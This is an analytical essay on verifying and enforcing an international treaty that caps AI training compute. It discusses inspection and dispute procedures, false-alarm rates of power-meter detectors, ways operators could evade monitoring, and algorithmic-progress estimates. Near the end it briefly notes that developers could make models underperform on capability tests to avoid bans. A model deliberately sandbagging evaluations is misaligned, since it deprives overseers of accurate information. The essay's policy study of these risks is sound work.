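Better analysis could let inspectors learn more from less intrusive measurements, but software that finds a prohibited run in power or network data can also reveal secrets in the same data. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier. The War on the Rocks article goes further, arguing that in AI, solving one verification problem can make another worse. If the inspected state withholds data to protect its secrets, inspectors become less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand more access.

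If the building meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated were read less often, for example, a rival would learn less about when a company trains its models, but the detector would miss most of the training runs.

The article proposes a standard of "filterability". Inspectors' equipment should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, so that nobody has to rely on a promise to ignore the rest. The inspected state should also be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The article calls it "conjecture" whether compute monitoring could meet this standard against a determined state.

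Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would meet much of that standard for network traffic. The operator would get a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so it could check that they had received only hashes. What inspectors kept would matter less, because even much better AI shouldn't be able to reconstruct a dataset from a hash. For this one channel, inspectors could gain assurance without a matching rise in their ability to infer secrets, which is an exception to the War on the Rocks argument.

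But the gateway doesn't cover the later steps of re-running the work, judging whether it was legal and guarding the building. Those steps require access to the contents or to the site, and Cankaya and colleagues leave them to other researchers.

The verification methods available soonest also make it hardest to limit what the other side learns. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, three that use technology (security features in chips, network taps and physical sensors) and three that use people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). They think the approaches that use people could provide some assurance with little preparation, while states could probably get around the technology until it improves substantially. But an engineer questioned about one training run knows about many others, and an intelligence agency won't show the other side what it has collected. Governments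 that wanted an agreement before the technology was ready could reveal less by starting with a high limit on training compute, or by requiring advance notice of only the largest runs.

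## What happens when reports do not match the evidence?

Inspectors will eventually find something that contradicts a report. Most mismatches will have innocent causes, and the MIRI draft sets out what governments could do about the rest. Governments would find it hard to act against the United States or China, because either country could block almost every step between asking a question and using force.

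### From a query to sanctions

Suppose a French operator declares that its 1,000 H100s were idle for two days of maintenance, but a sealed power meter shows them running at full load. Those 48,000 chip-hours are enough for about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. That total is well below the general ceiling but above the limit for further training of an existing model.

Under Article XI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, any member state may raise a concern about another. For example, if the United States raised one about France, it would notify France, the head of the inspectorate and the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. France would have 36 hours to acknowledge the query and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues chose five because AI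 moves quickly, and they think even five may be too long.

If the answer didn't settle the matter, the United States could ask the Council for help. The Council could have the inspectorate gather documents, hold closed technical meetings and recommend a solution. Inspectors can already enter the registered cluster, but if they suspected that the operator had moved the model to an unregistered building, they would need both Council members to approve a challenge inspection before they could search it. France would then have 24 hours to let them in, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search anyone leaving. France and the United States would both have to accept the inspectors. No country has to admit more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

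A challenge inspection is better at finding undeclared chips than at showing what they computed. An operator can erase a disk in 24 hours but would struggle to remove a cluster unnoticed, because a thousand H100s fill 125 servers, each weighing over 100 kilograms.

The inspectorate has two ways to stop computation while a dispute continues. It can require chips to be switched off if it can't verify their use, which would apply in the French case. It can also pause a training run, but only if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". A false report wouldn't justify a pause, so negotiators may want to add it as a ground.

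| Step | Who decides | Deadline | Can the United States or China block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any member state | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to explain | No |
| Refusing approval for a new training run | Either country's inspector | None | No |
| Switching off chips or pausing a run | Inspectorate | None | Yes, by veto |
| Challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision | Yes |
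| Extra monitoring, surrender of chips, call for sanctions | Council, by consensus | None | Yes |
| Protective action, such as sabotage or a military strike | Any member state | None | No |

If China were the suspect, inspectors could search an unregistered Chinese building only with China's consent, and the Council could find a violation only if China agreed. France has no such veto, so the procedure is much stronger against France. The United States and China would still have their own intelligence services, and the inspectorate would have to give both countries everything it learned. Either country could therefore establish that the other had cheated but be unable to obtain a formal finding.

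The most practical penalty either country can impose on the other is refusing to approve its next training runs, but this would have little effect on a government already training in secret.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. In a council of two, stopping an inspection would take both votes, so either country could force one to go ahead. The limit of 20 inspections a year would prevent harassment. Removing the suspected country's vote on violations would work less well and would need a larger council, because in a council of two the accuser would then decide alone.

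### Telling an error from a violation

Before anyone accuses a government, inspectors need to work out what kind of mismatch they have found.

| Discrepancy | Evidence that identifies it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Other figures in the report contradict it, and older records give the right number | Correct the entry and look for a pattern |
| Run that exceeded its estimate | Same code and run identifier, with checkpoints continuing past the approved total | New approval, or a halt at the ceiling |
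| Missing logs | Other instruments cover the same hours and agree with the declaration | Repair the log, or switch off the chips if nothing else covers the gap |
| Sensor alarm | A different kind of sensor, or a repeat of the declared work to see whether the alarm returns | Explanation from the operator, then a check on site |
| Unreported run | Unexplained chip-hours, together with checkpoints, saved parameters or a witness | Halt the run, secure the evidence and go to the Council |

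Simple arithmetic can expose many clerical errors. If the French company from the earlier example had typed 4.99 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 4.99 × 10^23, it would seem to have used five times the permitted maximum. But its 140,000 chip-hours could supply only about 10^24 FLOP even at full rated speed, so the reported figure would require an impossible utilisation of 500%. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate training and sometimes understate it, so an operator whose errors always understate it deserves a closer look.

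A missing log matters more when the cluster is larger. During a 12-hour gap in the logs, 1,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the post-training limit. In the same period, 100,000 H100s could complete four unrecorded training runs at the general ceiling.

An overrun can have serious legal consequences. Under Article II, inspectors must assume that unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. That assumption would apply even to a developer who miscounted and finished at 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, which could help another state justify protective action. The draft requires such action to be necessary and proportionate, but developers should also have a chance to rebut the assumption, especially if they reported the overrun themselves. A state that finds a prohibited run on its territory has to report it, and it will be less willing to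 do so if reporting brings the same penalty as getting caught.

### How many alarms would be false?

The power-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues gives two false-alarm rates, 1% and 0.1%, which apply to different tests. The 1% rate is for a single five-minute reading, and a day has 288 of those. The 0.1% rate is for a longer test that combines many readings. If 500 clusters each had a meter:

false alarms per day = clusters × tests per day × false-alarm rate

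- five-minute readings: 500 × 288 × 0.01 = 1,440, or about three per cluster
- day-long tests: 500 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.5, or one every two days

The second result holds only if inspectors restart every test daily. In the study, 0.1% is the chance of a false alarm over the whole time inspectors watch a cluster, whether a day or a year.

Inspectors would have good reason to restart the tests, because a long quiet period makes them slower to raise an alarm. Each test keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after suspicious readings and tends to fall after ordinary ones. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 1,000. Just after a restart, two of the most suspicious readings possible are enough, so an alarm could come within ten minutes. After 90 quiet days, the score would be so low that it would take almost five days of such readings to raise an alarm.

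In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, Kimpson and colleagues recorded three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, 500 clusters would produce about three false alarms every four days, though the statistical uncertainty allows for as many as two a day. Real sites could produce more, because lawful work with a regular rhythm could set off the same meter every night.

Hardware can also cause false alarms. On one A100, the chip's power management produced a cycle of two to three seconds whenever the load varied. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of similar interference from their instruments, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping one for each data centre. But an operator who knew the list could hide training by timing it to match a listed cycle.

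Even one false alarm every two days adds up to about 180 a year. If one of the 500 clusters hid a training run during that year, more than 99% of the alarms would still be false. If inspectors checked each alarm with a different kind of sensor that wrongly confirmed 1% of the false ones, about two false alarms a year would remain. That is few enough to justify a formal query each time. This works only if the two sensors make mistakes for unrelated reasons.

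### How much undeclared compute matters, and how soon?

Nuclear inspectors also have to decide which discrepancies matter, because a plant's accounts never balance perfectly. Some material sticks to pipes, and every measurement has an error. The IAEA judges discrepancies against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

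"Timely detection" means discovering the loss of that amount before a state could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA aims to detect a loss of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, and a loss of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, within a year.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) asks how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly, but he doesn't suggest numbers. For the MIRI draft, a sensible significant quantity would be the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, or about 28,000 H100-hours, because a violator can start from an existing model. If an agreement only required notice of runs above 10^26 FLOP, the significant quantity could be a thousand times larger.

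Inspectors would also have to carry unexplained compute forward from one report to the next. The IAEA guards against both the sudden removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material and its gradual removal in small amounts. Similarly, an operator that left 4 × 10^22 FLOP unexplained each quarter would accumulate more than 10^23 FLOP by the end of the third quarter.

The IAEA's idea of timeliness is harder to apply to AI training. Stolen plutonium still has to be made into a weapon, but a trained model is ready to use, so inspectors have to detect a training run before it ends. Daley describes later detection as "information, not a warning". Wasil and colleagues similarly say that inspectors should detect a violation before a country gains any meaningful advantage from it.

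The query and challenge inspection in the MIRI draft could take six days even if the Council agreed at once. That might be quick enough to stop a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take 12 days on 100,000 H100s, but stopping a run of 10^23 FLOP on the same chips would require the automatic shutdown described earlier. Governments could then use the dispute procedure to decide whether to switch the chips back on.

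### Who would act on a breach?

Good reporting deters cheating only if a violator expects someone to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a violation, but other governments have only a 10% chance of acting on one that is detected. The violator then faces a 9.5% chance of punishment. Raising the chance of detection to 99% would increase this to just 9.9%, whereas doubling the chance of action would increase it to 19%. Detection has some value even without punishment, because a rival that discovers a secret training run can speed up its own programme, but that would be a poor outcome for an agreement meant to stop the race.

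Past treaties give reason to doubt that responding to a violation will restore compliance. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. The United States responded to Russian violations of the INF Treaty by withdrawing in 2019, which ended the limits for both countries.

The MIRI draft relies mainly on protective action, which any member state may take without the Council's permission. Except in emergencies, states would first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that acted would publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

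Scher and colleagues make the threat of force explicit because they consider it central to deterrence. The threat is most credible against smaller countries, because an American strike on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, whatever China had promised about retaliation. The threat would deter the American and Chinese governments only if they believed it, and that belief would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

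Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on penalties that increase in steps, such as extra inspections or the loss of market access. Economic penalties seem more believable between the two countries, since either could impose them alone. Other proposals offer less detail. Miotti's treaty leaves enforcement to later negotiations, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves it to national safety institutes. Wasil and colleagues leave proportionate penalties to future research.

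Even if governments agreed on penalties, they could still dispute the evidence. Daley gives an example from the nuclear test ban negotiations. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody knew how easily it could do this without leaving other traces. Opponents of a ban assumed that cheating would be easy, and supporters assumed it would be hard. Similarly, a government that wanted to leave a compute agreement could treat an ambiguous alarm as proof of cheating, while one that wanted to save the agreement might explain away a real violation.

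Daley suggests that the two countries test monitoring methods together before settling their negotiating positions, and that a trusted panel publish the uncertainties. The countries could then judge any alarm by error rates that both had already accepted.

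## Would a fixed limit keep its meaning as algorithms improve?

Even if every state obeyed a fixed limit on training compute, the limit would allow more capable models each year. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so developers need fewer FLOP to reach the same capability, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. Estimates of its speed differ widely, but even the lower ones imply that a limit of 10^24 FLOP would permit much more capable models after three years than at the start.

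### How fast is algorithmic progress?

The MIRI draft relies on the best-known estimate, which comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Their data covered 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

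Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one capability scale, then separated the effect of compute from everything else:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so:

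annual fall in required compute = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on *k*. It is a factor of 4 a year using only the Llama 2 family, and 20 using only Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI measured how quickly others catch up with an existing model. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's answers. For each score on a widely used index of ten tests, MIRI took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median factor of 16 a year, or about 60 using a weighted average. Each line used only two to eight models, and the factors for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year.

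Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in a comment on the full version of MIRI's post that the result depended largely on two unusually inefficient models. When the post's author removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the method overestimates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, but he agrees that 3 times a year is too low a figure for catching up.

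Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates of algorithmic progress, ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more sceptical of rapid exponential gains. One of its examples is nanochat, a small training project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 at 1/600 of the training cost. That is a fall in cost of about 2.6-fold a year over almost seven years, and cheaper hardware presumably accounts for some of it.

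A treaty might slow this progress. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments in which most innovations together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain came from a few innovations that save more as training runs get larger. For example, replacing an older design with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If future innovations follow this pattern, a cap on the size of runs would also limit their benefit. But the largest of these experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the MIRI reporting threshold, so the pattern may not hold for the runs a treaty would cover. Epoch AI also credits much of the progress to better data, which developers can produce without large training runs.

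### The same limit three years later

If the required compute falls by a constant factor each year:

equivalent compute = limit × (annual factor)^years

The table applies this to the MIRI limits over three years. The last three columns show how far each limit would have to fall to keep its original meaning.

| Annual fall in required compute | What 10^24 FLOP achieves, in today's FLOP | Ceiling (now 10^24) | Post-training limit (now 10^23) | Cluster size to register (now 16 H100-equivalents) |
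|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^21 | 0.6 |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 0.07 |
| 16 times | 4 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.004 |

Even in the first row, a legal run would match one well above the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union presumes systemic risk.

The 4 × 10^27 in the last row is hypothetical, because MIRI's rate describes catching up with existing models, and no known run had used that much compute when MIRI calculated the rate. If an agreement stopped larger runs, developers could catch up with the best existing models, but then there would be no better model to catch up with. If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a model that took 10^26 FLOP after about 20 months. At 3-fold a year, it would take a little over four years.

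A fixed limit would still slow AI development. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute were held constant, it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, though the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. The limit would therefore cut the pace by almost half, which might satisfy a government that wanted more time to adapt but not one that wanted a halt.

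The MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, sets its ceiling at a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that buffer lasts one year, so some of it has probably gone already.

### Lowering the limits

Under Article III of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the inspectorate can change the FLOP limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The procedure is fast enough, since even if algorithms became 16 times more efficient each year, the compute required for a given capability would fall by only a fifth in thirty days. A bigger problem is that either the United States or China could veto the change by withholding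 approval, which would bring back the old limit.

Negotiators could reverse that default by adding a schedule that lowers the limits every year unless both governments agree to stop. They would then have to choose a rate, and the estimates give little guidance. The draft provides for testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the inspectorate could gather better evidence by comparing each year's models with the previous year's.

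According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act allows the Commission to update its 10^25 FLOP threshold but contains no formula for doing so, and one group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10^26. A higher threshold makes sense for a rule meant to single out the largest models, but an agreement meant to limit capability would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve.

Lower limits also prohibit more ordinary work. The 100-million-token fine-tune described at the start takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year and the post-training limit were lowered to match, the limit after three years would still be about 90 times that amount. If they improved 16-fold a year, the limit would fall below what the fine-tune needs, making it illegal.

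If the ceiling fell to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP but the cluster threshold didn't change, 16 unregistered H100s could reach the ceiling in 27 days, instead of the two years they need to reach the current one. If the threshold also fell, threefold each year, it would drop to a single H100 after two and a half years. At sixteenfold each year, this would take one year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

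### Restricting research and testing models

The MIRI draft restricts research so that the limits don't have to be lowered as far. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the ceiling would weaken over three years by a factor of 1.4 instead of 27. At the faster rate, it would weaken by a factor of 2.3 instead of about 4,100.

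However, progress may not slow in proportion. Scher knows of no reliable way to detect experiments as small as those behind many recent innovations. AI systems may soon do much of the research, and copies of them are harder to find than human experts. A single discovery could also matter more than years of small improvements. The 2024 paper estimated that the transformer alone cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, which is equivalent to almost two years of progress at the average rate.

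The restrictions would apply to perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including interviews, automatic review of code and monitoring software on work computers. Some of these are not ready to use, and Scher expects that some may prove undesirable.

One item on the list, testing models for unexplained capability gains, would also help inspectors revise the limits. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP and approved methods performed far better than similar models, its developer might have used prohibited research. Even if the developer had done nothing wrong, the result would be a reason to lower the limit. Ansari thinks compute limits will eventually need support from such tests.

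Tests come too late to prevent a model's creation. Also, if a high score could get a model banned, its developer would have a reason to make it perform badly. Inspectors would need enough access to check for that, and many developers and governments would resist giving it.

### Where does enforcement break down?

Lowering a limit helps only if inspectors can still enforce it. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a measure stops working, and look for that point in three tasks.

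They expect checks at registered sites to keep working as the threshold falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can cut the power as a last resort. They also expect control of new chips to keep working, because the supply chain is narrow. The search for hidden sites would fail first, since it gets much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

By this argument, the MIRI ceiling is already below the breaking point, since a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach it in 28 hours. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP starts above that point, because the same cluster would need over three years to reach it. But if governments lowered that ceiling to keep pace with algorithms, the cluster could eventually break it with less than a year of training. That would happen after about 13 months if algorithms became 3 times more efficient each year, or after five months if they became 16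 times more efficient each year.

Koopmanschap and Barten are probably too optimistic about registered sites. On 100,000 H100s, a run of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP lasts six minutes and uses 0.005% of a quarter's chip-hours, compared with 0.13% for a run of 10^24. To detect the smaller run, inspectors would have to account for the cluster's time 27 times more precisely, and sampling methods would need about 27 times as many checks. Cutting the power would still prevent such runs, but it would also end the services that the register is supposed to allow.

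Their argument also assumes that no new chips escape the tracking system, so inspectors have to find hidden chips only once. They acknowledge that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the threshold falls. If one in every 100,000 of the world's 20.2 million AI chips went missing, the thief would have about 200, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in two months. If tracking did work, time would help inspectors, because owners of hidden chips couldn't replace those that broke.

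The analysis covers only specialised AI chips. If the threshold were low enough, gaming cards and ordinary processors would matter too, and their supply is much harder to control. Ansari describes a sceptic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This seems exaggerated while large runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips, but each cut in the limit would make it more accurate.

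Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside legal and political obstacles, which could stop inspectors before technical ones do. Searching a few hundred large data centres is diplomatically manageable, but searching thousands of small businesses would need far more warrants and public tolerance.

### Is compute too poor a proxy?

Some critics think a compute limit would fail however it was revised. Ansari quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. One reason is that developers can make a trained model more capable by letting it reason for longer. Ansari also cites another researcher, Puri, who found that models far below current thresholds can still be dangerous. A treaty based on compute could therefore block many harmless models and permit some harmful ones.

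Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict it before training, so they use compute as "an available proxy". This explains why negotiators would use compute, but it doesn't establish whether compute tracks capability closely enough.

According to figures from Ho and colleagues, ten times as much training compute raises capability by about 0.39 units on their scale, which is what better algorithms and data add in 16 months. Compute is therefore reasonable for comparing models from the same year that use similar methods, but poor for comparing models several years apart. This is a strong argument against a permanent limit in a treaty, but a weaker one against a limit that inspectors revise every year.

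A perplexity limit like the one Pachocki proposed would need fewer revisions, and inspectors could apply it before training by forecasting perplexity from small trial runs. They would have to see the trial runs and check that the developer hadn't made them look worse than they were. These checks would be too demanding for every small run, but under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already read the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP.
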